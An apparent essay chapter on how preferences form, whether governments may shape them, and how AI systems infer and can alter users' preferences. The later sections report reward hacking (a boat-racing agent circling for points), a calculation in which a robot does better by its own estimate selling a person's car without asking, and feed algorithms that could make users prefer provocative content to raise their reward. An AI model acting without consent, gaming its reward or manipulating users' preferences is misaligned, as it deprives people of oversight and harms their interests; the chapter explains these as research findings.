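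None of the tests is reliable enough to decide by itself whether a preference should count. They are more useful for deciding when a planner should look for more evidence. If preferences are evidence of welfare, as Hausman and McPherson hold, a preference with a doubtful history is weaker evidence.

A real choice is often the most useful further evidence. Elster proposed letting people try new alternatives without committing themselves, and giving more weight to the preferences of those who know both options. The ministry would learn more from offering Grace a month's trial of an evening class than from another survey. Elster warned against taking this too far, however, because people who kept switching between ways of life would be better informed but would have less character.

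### Discounting a want and changing it

To discount a preference is to give it less weight in a decision. A reason to discount a preference isn't automatically a reason to try to change it. A council deciding whether to subsidise the chocolate factory could reasonably give Ben's craving little weight, but it would need a separate argument for trying to cure him of it. Hayek thought Galbraith had made a similar leap, from the claim that advertising creates wants to a case for coercing people into spending their incomes on things Galbraith approved of.

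Similarly, the ministry could open the evening class even though Grace would pay nothing for it. This would give her another option and leave her free to stay at home. If the ministry also campaigned against her view of women's education, it would need to show that it was entitled to do so, and the doubtful origin of her view would be only part of that argument.

Someone can also be entitled to act against a preference when the way it was formed gives no reason to discount it. A school may teach music to children who would rather watch cartoons, even if nobody manipulated them into liking cartoons. Its authority comes from its duty to educate them and from their parents' consent.

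If only preference satisfaction matters, the ministry could satisfy the young women who still want an education either by educating them or, more cheaply, by persuading them to want what they have. Discounting preferences that result from exclusion rules out the second option, because the contentment it produced would count for little.

But discounting preferences because of how they were formed also gives planners a new way to ignore people. Every preference has a history, and a planner who dislikes what someone wants can usually find something suspicious in that history. Planners should at least apply the same test to preferences that favour their plan. If the city discounts Ben's attachment to his car because he formed it when the streets were dangerous for cycling, it should also discount the love of cycling he develops after the city removes his parking space.

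## May a government set out to change what people want?

Suppose the ministry that opens Grace's evening class also broadcasts radio plays meant to make women like her want to study. Governments change people's wants all the time without trying to, so part of the dispute is about whether doing it deliberately is morally different.

### Foreseen effects and intended ones

A planner foresees an effect on preferences if she expects it, and intends it if it is part of her reason for the policy. We can tell the two apart by asking whether she would choose the same policy if it left everyone's tastes unchanged. A council that builds a cycle lane to prevent accidents would still build it, so Ben's new liking for cycling is a side effect. But the council paid for the cycling club so that he would come to enjoy cycling, and it would have had no reason to fund the club otherwise.

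Some policies that look like the lane are more like the club. Ana and Ben's lane was worth 10 euros a month by their original preferences and 40 if Ben took to cycling. If the lane costs 15 euros a month to build and maintain, the council can justify it only by counting tastes that the lane itself will create. The council is then relying on a change in Ben's preferences, even though it is building a lane and not running a campaign.

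Intention also affects what the council does next. If Ben still prefers his car, a council that wanted him to love cycling has a reason to try something stronger, while one that wanted fewer accidents has no reason to respond.

### Is shaping preferences unavoidable?

Many people who defend deliberate shaping argue that governments inevitably influence preferences and should therefore at least choose that influence well. Schools have to teach some books and not others. A city has to lay out its streets somehow, and people get used to travelling in the way the layout makes easy. Mattauch and colleagues cite a study of people who moved from cities with good public transport to places where most people drive. The movers tended to own fewer cars, apparently because they had learned to like living with fewer. Another study found that Americans who reached driving age during the 1979 oil crisis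 were less likely to drive to work in 2000.

In VoxEU, Konc, Mattauch and Stern answer the charge of paternalism by pointing out that existing streets and the car industry's advertisements shape preferences too, so leaving things as they are doesn't avoid the problem. They warn that special interests may shape preferences for their own benefit unless a society debates how preferences form and controls the decisions that affect them.

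The argument shows that nobody can reasonably demand a government with no effect on preferences, but not that a government may aim at such effects whenever it likes. A doctor can't help affecting her patients' moods by the way she talks to them. That gives her a reason to choose the kinder of two ways to deliver the same news, but it doesn't entitle her to slip them a drug that makes them cheerful. Similarly, a council that must choose between two equally good street plans can reasonably pick the one that will leave people with healthier tastes. But nobody has to broadcast radio plays, so the ministry can't defend them as unavoidable.

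Intended influence is also likely to be stronger than the side effects of other policies. Those side effects often conflict, as when one department widens roads while another subsidises buses. A government with a definite aim can coordinate its departments, measure the results and put more pressure on people who haven't changed.

Schools are the hardest case for anyone who objects to all deliberate shaping of preferences, because a teacher can't choose a curriculum without some idea of what is worth learning to enjoy. Randomised programmes have made children more generous and more patient, and few people would object to that aim. But children, unlike Ben, need adults to form their tastes and have few settled preferences to override.

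Liberals who want the state to be neutral between ways of life can accept much of this. No government could affect all ways of life equally, since even a petrol tax makes it harder to live as a keen motorist. John Rawls and many later liberals therefore ask for neutrality in a government's reasons, not its effects. A carbon tax can pass this test, because emissions harm other people whether or not driving is a good way to live, but a campaign that presents cycling as the nobler life fails it. If the state campaigns to make people love cycling because car emissions harm others, its reason is neutral, but it is still trying to change what people want when it could charge them for the harm instead.

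### A carbon tax that also changes tastes

In the model of Mattauch and colleagues, a person chooses between a clean good and a dirty one. Her preferences depend on a number, *a*, between 0 and 1, which measures how much she appreciates the clean good. A tax normally changes only relative prices. Here it can also change *a*, which shifts her utility curves, so that she would choose a different mix of goods even at the old prices. In one version of the model,

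clean ÷ dirty = (price of dirty with tax ÷ price of clean)² × a ÷ (1 − a).

Suppose a tram trip and a car trip each cost 1 euro before tax, *a* is 0.3 at first, and a city wants residents to make as many tram trips as car trips. Without a tax, they make 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 0.43 tram trips for each car trip. The tax needed to reach the target depends on how the tax affects *a*.

| Effect of each 10 percentage points of tax on *a* | Tax needed |
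|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Raises it by 0.01 | 39% |
| Lowers it by 0.01 | 100% |
| Lowers it by 0.015 | No tax is high enough |

In the last row, residents resent the tax so much that, before the city reaches its target, their falling appreciation of trams outweighs the effect of the higher price of driving. In general, when people can substitute one good for the other, a tax that crowds in green motives can be lower than the standard tax, and one that crowds them out has to be higher.

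A government can make this adjustment without judging anyone's tastes. The emissions target is fixed in the model, so it doesn't change when preferences do, unlike the target in Brennan's example. The government has to forecast how the tax will affect people's tastes, but it doesn't have to want that effect.

The model is a much worse guide to which tastes people ought to have. If the carbon price is too low and dirty goods are cheap, a consumer can be better off with a stronger taste for them, because she then gets more satisfaction for her money. A planner who chose tastes on this basis would teach people to love whatever was cheap, much as Grace's village taught her to be content without school. The calculation also depends on comparing a person's satisfaction before and after her tastes change. Mattauch and colleagues acknowledge that capturing all this in a single number is a "heroic"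 assumption.

They also consider transport that one generation pays for and the next grows up with. If the second generation finds trams cheaper and more appealing, an analyst who counts only the lower price will undervalue the investment. Counting the added appeal doesn't override anyone's existing tastes, since the future passengers haven't formed theirs yet. But the same reasoning would raise the estimated value of a motorway, because children who grow up beside one may learn to love driving. The planner needs some other reason to favour the trams, such as the climate target.

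### How far would neighbours spread the change?

Konc, Savin and van den Bergh (2021), in *The Social Multiplier of Environmental Policy*, simulated 10,000 consumers, each linked to four others on average. In their main version,

taste for high-carbon goods = 0.7 × own fixed taste + 0.3 × high-carbon share of what neighbours consume.

Suppose a tax makes Ana drive less. Ben sees this and comes to like driving a little less, so he drives less too, which in turn influences Ana. When the tax was set to halve high-carbon consumption, this mutual influence multiplied the tax's effect by 1.30, so the tax could be 38 per cent lower. A city that would need a tax of 100 euros if people ignored their neighbours would need only 62 euros. The VoxEU summary describes the tax as 38 per cent more effective, but the 38 per cent is the reduction in the tax.

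This result comes from a model, and nobody has measured such an effect for an actual carbon tax. Konc and colleagues found no direct estimate of how strongly neighbours influence tastes, so they derived the figure of 0.3 from a laboratory game about contributing to a shared fund. They also assumed that people copy what their neighbours buy without considering how prices influenced those purchases. If Ben instead works out how far the tax explains Ana's switch to the tram, copying can make the tax less effective when the two goods are substitutes. Konc and colleagues think this is less realistic, because Ben would have to do complicated calculations. Copying also helps less in a polarised population, since people who strongly favour one good respond little to their neighbours.

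So far the change in tastes is a side effect, and the government can set a lower tax. But Konc and colleagues also suggest ways to strengthen the effect, such as telling households how their consumption compares with other people's or aiming subsidies and marketing at the best-connected people. These would be deliberate attempts to shape preferences. The comparison gives Ben a true fact to use as he likes, but paying his most popular colleague to be seen on the tram would work best if Ben didn't know about the payment.

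### A tax set high in order to change tastes

Besley and Persson (2023), in *The Political Economics of Green Transitions*, modelled a shift to green products in which people's values change along with prices, and politicians can't commit to future policies. Parties competing for votes choose the tax that is best for the present. Dögnitz, Konc and Mattauch (2024), in a discussion paper, calculated the taxes a planner would set if she could plan decades ahead. Her tax on polluting goods starts at about four times the level the parties would choose, rises briefly and then falls as more people come to prefer green products. Ignoring the change in preferences lowers total welfare over fifty years by 4.6 per cent. The journal version, *Green Transitions under Changing Preferences* (2026), also finds a tax that starts high and later declines.

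Part of this tax exists only because it changes people's tastes. The planner accepts lower welfare at first so that more people will have green preferences later. She is therefore deliberately shaping preferences, even though her only tool is a price.

Some of the gain comes from reducing pollution, which harms everyone in the model whatever their tastes. But the model also counts the extra satisfaction people get from green products once they have come to prefer them. This is open to the same objection as counting the scarf buyers' new desire as a benefit to them. The results also depend on how quickly tastes change. Dögnitz and colleagues had no measured speed, so they chose one at which the whole population could change its tastes within the simulated period.

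Van der Ploeg and Venables are less optimistic in *Triggering the Green Transition*. In their model, influence between consumers can keep a society stuck with polluting products unless policy passes a critical threshold. Even taxes that fully charge people for climate damage and for their influence on each other may fall short of that threshold. If such taxes start a transition, the benefits may not exceed the costs. A planner who sets a high tax to change tastes is therefore betting that she knows where the threshold is and that crossing it is worthwhile.

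### Who may call one want better than another?

In the late 1950s, the economist Richard Musgrave introduced the term "merit wants" for goods that governments provide because they think people want too little of them. Economists now usually call these merit goods. His examples included free education and subsidised school lunches. Providing such goods needn't involve shaping preferences, since a free lunch changes what a child can eat but not necessarily what she likes. But if the government believes that people undervalue good food, teaching them to value it is an obvious next step. Musgrave's concept doesn't give officials a way to check whether such a belief is correct.

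Sunstein offered a democratic answer in a 1991 article. He argued that people often want different things as citizens and as consumers, and that the law may follow their judgments as citizens. Someone who watches light entertainment every evening might vote for serious public broadcasting because she would like herself or her children to have better tastes. This argument extends Knight's point about people who want better wants. It justifies the policy well to viewers who voted for it, but a neighbour who likes light entertainment and voted against the policy has not chosen to have his tastes changed. The majority can fairly ask him to help pay for the programmes, but it needs a further argument if it aims to change what he wants.

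The economist Samuel Bowles treats the formation of preferences as a public concern because policies depend on citizens' values and can damage them. *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2026) reports a survey of a representative sample of 3,306 Germans. The survey found that enforced restrictions to promote carbon-neutral lifestyles would provoke strong opposition, even from people who would adopt such lifestyles, because people see the restrictions as limiting freedom. Schmelz and Bowles conclude that policies can weaken or cultivate green values, depending on their design.

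Their survey gives a government a good reason not to destroy motives that its policies rely on. Preserving these motives is much easier to defend than creating new ones, because citizens already hold the values behind them. The survey also suggests that a government trying to make people greener by force may achieve the opposite, although survey answers are an uncertain guide to how people would react in practice.

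### Planners have interests too

Public choice theory, which James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock helped found, treats politicians and officials as people with aims of their own. A transport department with a large tram budget benefits if residents want trams, and a governing party benefits if voters want what it can cheaply provide. Officials who shape preferences may therefore choose the ones that serve their own interests.

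Mattauch and colleagues observe that some governments run environmental awareness campaigns but can't set carbon prices nearly high enough, partly because voters dislike the prices. They suggest that changing preferences may sometimes be politically easier than changing prices. A public choice theorist would take this as a warning that a minister may prefer persuasion because it provokes less resistance than a tax.

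Officials can also make honest mistakes. The economist Edward Glaeser argued in 2006 that consumers have more reason than officials to correct errors that affect their own lives. If the council wrongly convinces Ben that he loves cycling, Ben is the one who has to ride in the rain. Glaeser added that an industry can persuade a few officials more cheaply than millions of buyers.

The usual reply to the public choice objection is that firms are self-interested too, so keeping the government out leaves advertisers to shape preferences. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that markets leave people's tastes alone. But a government can set a compulsory curriculum and pay for its campaigns from taxes, while a car maker has rivals and can't force anyone to attend lessons. The objection is a reason to deny sole control over a change in preferences to the people who gain from it, but it doesn't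 rule out all deliberate shaping.

### Publicity, consent and democratic control

The publicity condition, which Sunstein and Thaler borrowed from Rawls for their nudges, requires a government to say openly what it is doing and why. It would rule out secretly paying Ben's colleague to ride the tram, but not openly drilling children in the government's opinions every morning.

People also don't have to believe what a government tells them. In *How malleable are pro-environmental preferences* (2025), a survey experiment in Luxembourg, information about how a carbon tax would redistribute money affected support more than information about the green projects it would fund. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, also influenced responses, especially among people sceptical of climate science. This bias limits the government's power over its critics, but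 it may also lead some of them to dismiss accurate information.

Consent works well for the cycling club, which Ben can join knowing that it aims to make him enjoy cycling. A city can't get everyone's consent to a new tax, so it may point to their approval afterwards. *Pigou Pushes Preferences* (Mattauch, Hepburn and Stern, 2018) reports that support for charging households for each bag of rubbish rose in a Swiss canton after a court ordered it to introduce the charge. The residents may have discovered that the charge worked well, or they may have just got used to it, in which case their approval is weak evidence in its favour. A government that wants real consent should ask people beforehand and tell them that it expects the policy to change their tastes.

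Mattauch and colleagues put most weight on democratic control. Voters can remove a government whose campaigns they resent, but not a car company. However, a government that changes young people's preferences can also influence the electorate that will later judge it. In *Endogenous Green Preferences*, Vora and Zappala (2025) used surveys from 38 countries to compare people of different ages in the same country and year. Those who had lived under stricter environmental policies as young adults were more supportive of such policies later in life.

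Frequent elections with real opposition reduce this danger, because each government has only a few years to influence voters. In the model that Dögnitz and colleagues use, parties cannot bind their successors, which prevents the best long-term tax. This limit also protects citizens, because today's government cannot commit the country to decades of changing their tastes.

### Reversibility and competition

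A government can make a policy easier to reverse by starting with a trial. Stockholm first introduced its congestion charge as a trial, during which public support rose. Later studies of Swedish congestion charges suggest that people got used to the charge rather than being persuaded by its benefits. Mattauch and colleagues report evidence that people oppose proposed increases in such charges more than charges that already exist. People who support a charge because they are used to it would do so whether or not it had improved their lives.

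A city can also remove a charge or a cycle lane more easily than it can restore people's earlier tastes. If Ben has come to love cycling, he may vote to keep a lane that he would once have voted to remove. A trial therefore protects residents better against traffic jams than against unwanted changes in their tastes. The city could learn more by extending the trial one district at a time and asking people in the remaining districts, whose tastes it has not yet affected, what they think of the results.

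Competition among sources of influence gives people a way to resist while their preferences are still forming. Hayek relied on it in his reply to Galbraith, and John Stuart Mill had made a similar argument about education in 1859. Mill feared that a general state education would make people alike, and accepted state schools only as one experiment competing with others. A government campaign for cycling is much less worrying if motoring clubs, opposition parties and independent newspapers can answer it. If all the other advertisements Ben sees are for cars, the campaign may even improve the competition.

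This safeguard is weakest where the state has a monopoly. Ben's street can have only one layout, and Grace's ministry may run the only school and the only radio station within reach. The ministry is still justified in offering her the class, because she can refuse it. Before it broadcasts the plays, it should let people who disagree with it use the same station.

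## What do AI systems assume when they infer preferences from behaviour?

A council can ask residents what they want or hold a vote, but an AI system that picks videos for millions of people has to infer most of their preferences from their behaviour. Its designers therefore need a theory linking behaviour to preferences, and they took Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference from economics. Under this theory, an observer who assumes that people choose what they prefer can infer their preferences from their choices.

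*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) finds this assumption in software that learns from demonstrations, in chatbots, and in systems that recommend posts and films. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, often treat values as preferences without defending the step. A review of 94 papers, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. According to IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, the designers of most widely used AI systems assume that a system that follows people's preferences will also follow their values.

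### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a designer gives a machine a reward function, a numerical score to maximise, and the machine learns by trial and error which actions score highest. This can go wrong if the score leaves out something the designer wants. One system trained on a boat-racing game never finished the course, because it could score more by going round in circles, crashing as it went.

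Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make a person's observed behaviour sensible. Suppose a car's software assumes that Ben dislikes long journeys and busy junctions, and that each junction bothers him as much as k extra minutes. He takes a 20-minute route with one junction over a 15-minute route with four, so 20 + k must be less than 15 + 4k, which means k is more than about 1.7. He also rejects a 30-minute route with no junctions, so k must be less than 10. The software can now plan routes for him in a city where he has never driven, which it could not do by copying his old journeys.

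One odd choice by Ben could throw these sums out, so most current methods allow for mistakes. They assume that

probability of choosing an option ∝ exp(β × its value to the person),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. If β is zero he chooses at random, and if it is very large he almost never errs. In between, he makes small mistakes more often than costly ones. But the formula depends only on β multiplied by value. If Ben cares a great deal about his route and chooses carelessly, he will behave exactly like someone who cares little and chooses carefully.

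Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped to develop this approach, wants machines to be uncertain about their purpose. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes assistance games, in which a robot must maximise a reward function that only a person knows. The robot starts with a range of possible reward functions and narrows it by watching the person, who knows that the robot is there and may try to teach it. On the first day, Ben might take an exaggerated detour to show the car how much he hates junctions. Software that treated this as ordinary driving would overestimate his dislike.

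A robot in this position has a reason to let people stop it. Suppose it estimates a 60 per cent chance that selling Ben's car would make him 10 units better off and a 40 per cent chance that it would make him 10 units worse off. The expected gain from selling at once is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot asks first, and Ben agrees only when the sale would benefit him, the expected gain is 0.6 × 10 = 6. This advantage depends on Ben's judgement. If he gives the wrong answer half the time, the expected gain from asking is only 1, and the robot would do better by its own estimate to sell without asking. Russell notes that researchers have extended assistance games to people who reason badly or don't know their own preferences, but the robot then needs some model of how people make mistakes.

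### Scores from pairwise comparisons

Chatbot developers cannot easily demonstrate every good answer, so they ask people to compare answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a labeller sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a program that scores any answer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

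The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which is the earlier choice rule applied to two options with β set to 1:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If A scores 1 point more than B, the probability that a labeller chooses A is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.37), or about 73 per cent. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' recorded choices as likely as possible. Only the gaps matter, so adding 100 points to every score would change nothing, as with a utility function.

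A gap of 1 could mean that one labeller wavers and picks A 73 times in 100, or that 73 labellers out of 100 always pick A and the other 27 never do. The formula treats both as random error around a single score, although in the second case the labellers disagree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that pooling labellers in this way amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to its position in each person's ranking. Engineers who pool comparisons have therefore, in effect, chosen a social welfare function that ignores how strongly people feel. If six labellers slightly prefer a short answer and four badly need a long one, the short answer wins.

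### Why more data can't settle it

Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a move that leads inevitably to defeat. A machine that assumed she was perfectly rational would infer that she wanted to lose. To avoid this mistake, the machine needs a model of how people actually think, including how few moves ahead they can see.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could learn both what a person wants and how she errs. They modelled a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her skill, bias and forgetfulness. They proved that any reward function fits any behaviour if we are free to choose the planner.

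| What Ben wants | How he chooses | What a helpful machine would do |
|---|---|---|
| To drive | He picks what he wants most | Keep the car ready |
| To cycle | He wrongly expects every ride to be slow | Show him journey times |
| Nothing in particular | He drives from habit, whatever he wants | Anything |
| To avoid driving | He always picks what he wants least | Hide his keys |

All four explanations predict the same behaviour. Watching Ben for longer would not help, because the problem remains even if the machine already knows what he would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. A wrong guess can be serious. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its regret, the shortfall from the best it could have done, is at least half the worst possible.

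When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory. The first row of the table can be turned into the last with two small changes, reversing what Ben wants and reversing how he chooses. The two programs are therefore about equally long, so we can't use simplicity to decide whether Ben wants something or its opposite. The explanation from habit may even be simpler than the true one, which would have to include details such as why an arbitrary number affects Ben's price for chocolate more than his price for wine. This claim about habit is a conjecture supported by informal arguments, and the formal results depend on using a reasonable programming language.

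To infer preferences from behaviour, a machine needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Behaviour alone can't supply these. People make such assumptions all the time, for example that the loser of a chess game was trying to win. Since people often agree about who is being irrational, they must share many of these assumptions. Machines could still learn a good deal about people's preferences, but whoever builds them has to supply some of the assumptions first.

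Asking Ben what he wants would help, but the machine would still need to make assumptions. His answer is also behaviour, and the machine has to assume that he means it, knows what he wants and would say the same if the questions were asked in a different order.

Preference purification faces the same difficulty, because the economist has to decide what counts as an error. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden doubt that consistent preferences exist underneath the errors, and engineers have to worry about that too. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even if Ben has a true reward function, a machine with a perfect record of his behaviour couldn't identify it.

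Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. On this assumption, the chess player probably wanted to win if she could only have spotted her mistake by looking ten moves ahead. A machine would also give more weight to choices people made after longer thought. This is a sensible normative assumption for chess, where we know what counts as success. It is less useful for the patients who accepted the option the hospital had already ticked, since they may have had no settled preference.

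### Engagement and considered preference

Social media companies mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies and time spent. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the chips, or he may have been hoping someone would take them away.

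In their model, a user has two selves. A thoughtful self decides whether to visit the platform and wants to leave when it has had enough. An impulsive self sometimes reaches for the next item before the thoughtful self can act. If v is the value of an item, W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere, q is the chance after each item that the thoughtful self still wants more, and p is the chance that the impulsive self takes over, then on average

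items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each line covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers those he viewed after he had had enough. He stays away if the expected benefit is negative. Suppose each item is worth 1.5 to Ben and his time is worth 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed per visit | Benefit to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
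| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
| Much harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Feed with the longest visits | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| Harder still | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

A company that measures only the length of visits can't distinguish the two feeds that hold Ben for 15 items, although one is worth nothing to him and the other is worth more than the original. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the feed with the longest visits always leaves the user with no benefit. If the company goes any further, its most engaged user suddenly quits. This happens even though the company in the model wants to make users happy, because it misreads their behaviour. But if items that are hard to put down are also more enjoyable, engagement and benefit can rise together up to a point.

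The model treats the preferences of Ben's thoughtful self as his real ones. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and a user's regret after an evening online would be good evidence for it. To show that real feeds diverge from what people want on reflection, researchers would have to ask them.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets in the platform's engagement ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

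Participants rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Those political tweets expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and the selection as a whole contained more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with recent tweets in order.

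The audit therefore suggests that engagement was a tolerable guide to what people said they wanted in general but a poor one for politics, which is a narrower conclusion than critics of social media often draw. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users as a whole, and the study covered a single short period.

Ranking by stated preferences has drawbacks too. When Milli and colleagues reordered each person's tweets by the answers that person gave, the new selection was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions might do better. Still, people can prefer, even on reflection, more agreement than is good for public debate, and a planner who thinks they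 do is no longer taking preferences as given.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) looked at broader values, such as tradition or care for others. In autumn 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) and compared the values they said they held with those expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that participants followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts were negatively correlated with participants' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a repeat of the study Republicans had a very small positive correlation.

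Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are partly responsible. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but they also replied to argue, and X's published formula gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Ana writes an angry answer to a post about banning bicycles, the ranking may count it as a strong sign that she wants more such posts. This explanation fits the data, but the data include only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and nobody has yet tested the explanation by experiment.

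### Standards for a role instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant, however accurately a system infers them. They argue that people form preferences from reasons and values, which a ranking leaves out. Suppose Ana prefers trains to planes. A system can't predict from this alone whether she would take an electric plane, because she might object to the emissions or be afraid of flying.

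They also point out that some options are too different for people to rank, such as staying poor in a democracy and moving to a rich country without political freedom. Giving each option a single score forces a ranking anyway. People's preferences also change, and people sometimes want things that harm others, so an assistant needs a further principle to decide which preferences to act on.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align each system with standards suited to its social role that the people affected should agree on. A good assistant would admit what it doesn't know about the user, help her think through hard choices without making them for her, respect her deeper values as well as her immediate requests, and refuse to harm other people. They accept that learning a reward function works well enough for limited tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people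 can usually say how much quality they would give up for a lower price.

They argue that developers already follow something like this approach while describing it as matching preferences. Labellers who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge how helpful, truthful or harmless each one is, so a labeller who enjoys sarcasm can still mark the polite answer as better. On this reading, the comparisons are evidence about a standard, and the reward model doesn't measure what any labeller wants for himself.

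A defender of preferences can find much of a reply to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues in Russell's account, published two years earlier. Russell uses "preferences" for a person's ranking of complete futures and the risks attached to them, so a wish to keep promises or to live in a fair society counts as much as a taste for chocolate. The machines he proposes would learn preferences from requests, permissions and social institutions as well as from choices, and would never be certain that they had learned them correctly. A defender can therefore argue that the faults Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found lie in crude scores and hasty inference, and that better models of people could correct them.

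The defender can also object on political grounds that somebody has to write the standard for a good assistant, and that a company that writes it gains some of the power over other people's lives that preference sovereignty denies to planners. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want those affected to negotiate the standards, but users of a chatbot have no obvious way to vote on its conduct. The proposal also doesn't avoid the problem of inference, because an assistant that respects Ana's values still has to find out what they are.

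Russell's reply is weakest where a person has no ranking to discover. Suppose Elena would accept either comfort care or life-extending care depending on how the form was laid out, and she asks a chatbot which to choose. A system designed to satisfy her preferences has none to satisfy here, and one that scores the options for her is making the choice itself. Under the ideal of a good assistant, the chatbot should explain what each kind of care involves and leave the decision to her. Malice raises a similar problem. Russell lists the preferences of evil people as an open question, and Harsanyi could exclude them from his sum only by making a moral judgement. A developer who trains a chatbot to refuse when Ben asks for help tormenting the cyclists next door is making the same kind of judgement.

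## What is an AI system rewarded for when it can change its users' preferences?

An AI system that learns what a user wants may also change what the user wants. Russell sees two problems here for a machine that is supposed to satisfy people's preferences. First, the machine has to decide whether to satisfy the preferences a person has in 2022, the ones they have in 2035 or some average over the years. Second, it may gradually alter the person's surroundings until they prefer things that are easier to provide. Russell compares this to propaganda that makes people more willing to comply with those in power. The machine can't just prevent all change, because newborn babies have to acquire adult preferences somehow.

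An AI system can manipulate its users without anyone designing it to, if it maximises a score that rises when their preferences change in a certain direction.

### A reward function that changes with the user

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The standard reinforcement learning model has states of the world, actions, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the user's state of mind, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. An action can change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. Each function can also score times when the user is in a different state of mind. For example, Ben can rate a week of angry posts by his current preferences, even if he would enjoy them by the time he saw them.

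Suppose a system chooses Ben's social media feed for four weeks. At first he values a week with a calm feed at 5 and a week with a provocative one at 3. One provocative week lowers the first value to 2 and raises the second to 8, and the change lasts.

| Values used to score the weeks | Four calm weeks | Four provocative weeks | Feed with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those Ben holds each week | 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20 | 3 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 27 | Provocative |
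| His initial values | 4 × 5 = 20 | 4 × 3 = 12 | Calm |
| His values after a provocative week | 4 × 2 = 8 | 4 × 8 = 32 | Provocative |

No mixture of calm and provocative weeks scores higher in any row. The system has the same facts about Ben each time, so its choice depends entirely on whose values its designers tell it to use. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning no plan is best by every set of values the user could come to hold.

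The first row shows how Russell's worry can come true without malice. The system accepts a loss of 2 points in the first week because Ben will give it 8 points a week afterwards instead of 5. But this total, like the one for the scarf buyers, adds points from two scales with no common unit. If we halve Ben's new values to 1 and 4, the provocative plan scores 3 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 15, which is less than the calm plan scores.

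Carroll and colleagues show that once designers have decided how to score a whole sequence of events, they can always treat Ben's values as part of the state of the world and use a single reward function for everything. This doesn't avoid the problem, because it doesn't help them decide how to score the sequence. Albert and Hahnel's fixed ranking of whole lives had the same limitation.

### Eight objectives

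Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers could give such a system. To apply them to Ben, we assume that without the system he would see a calm feed and keep his initial values.

| Objective | Values that score each week | Feed Ben gets | Closest standard in economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he holds that week | Provocative | Old tastes before a campaign, new tastes after it |
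| Final reward | Those he holds at the end | Provocative | Approval afterwards |
| Initial reward | Those he holds at the start | Calm | Present preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have held without the system | Calm | Preferences without the policy |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he holds that week, with no influence on them allowed | Calm | A ban on preference shaping |
| Myopic reward | Those he holds now, looking only one week ahead | Calm | One step in von Weizsäcker's improvement sequence |
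| Privileged reward | A set the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Harsanyi's informed preferences |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to hold | Calm | Agreement of old and new preferences |

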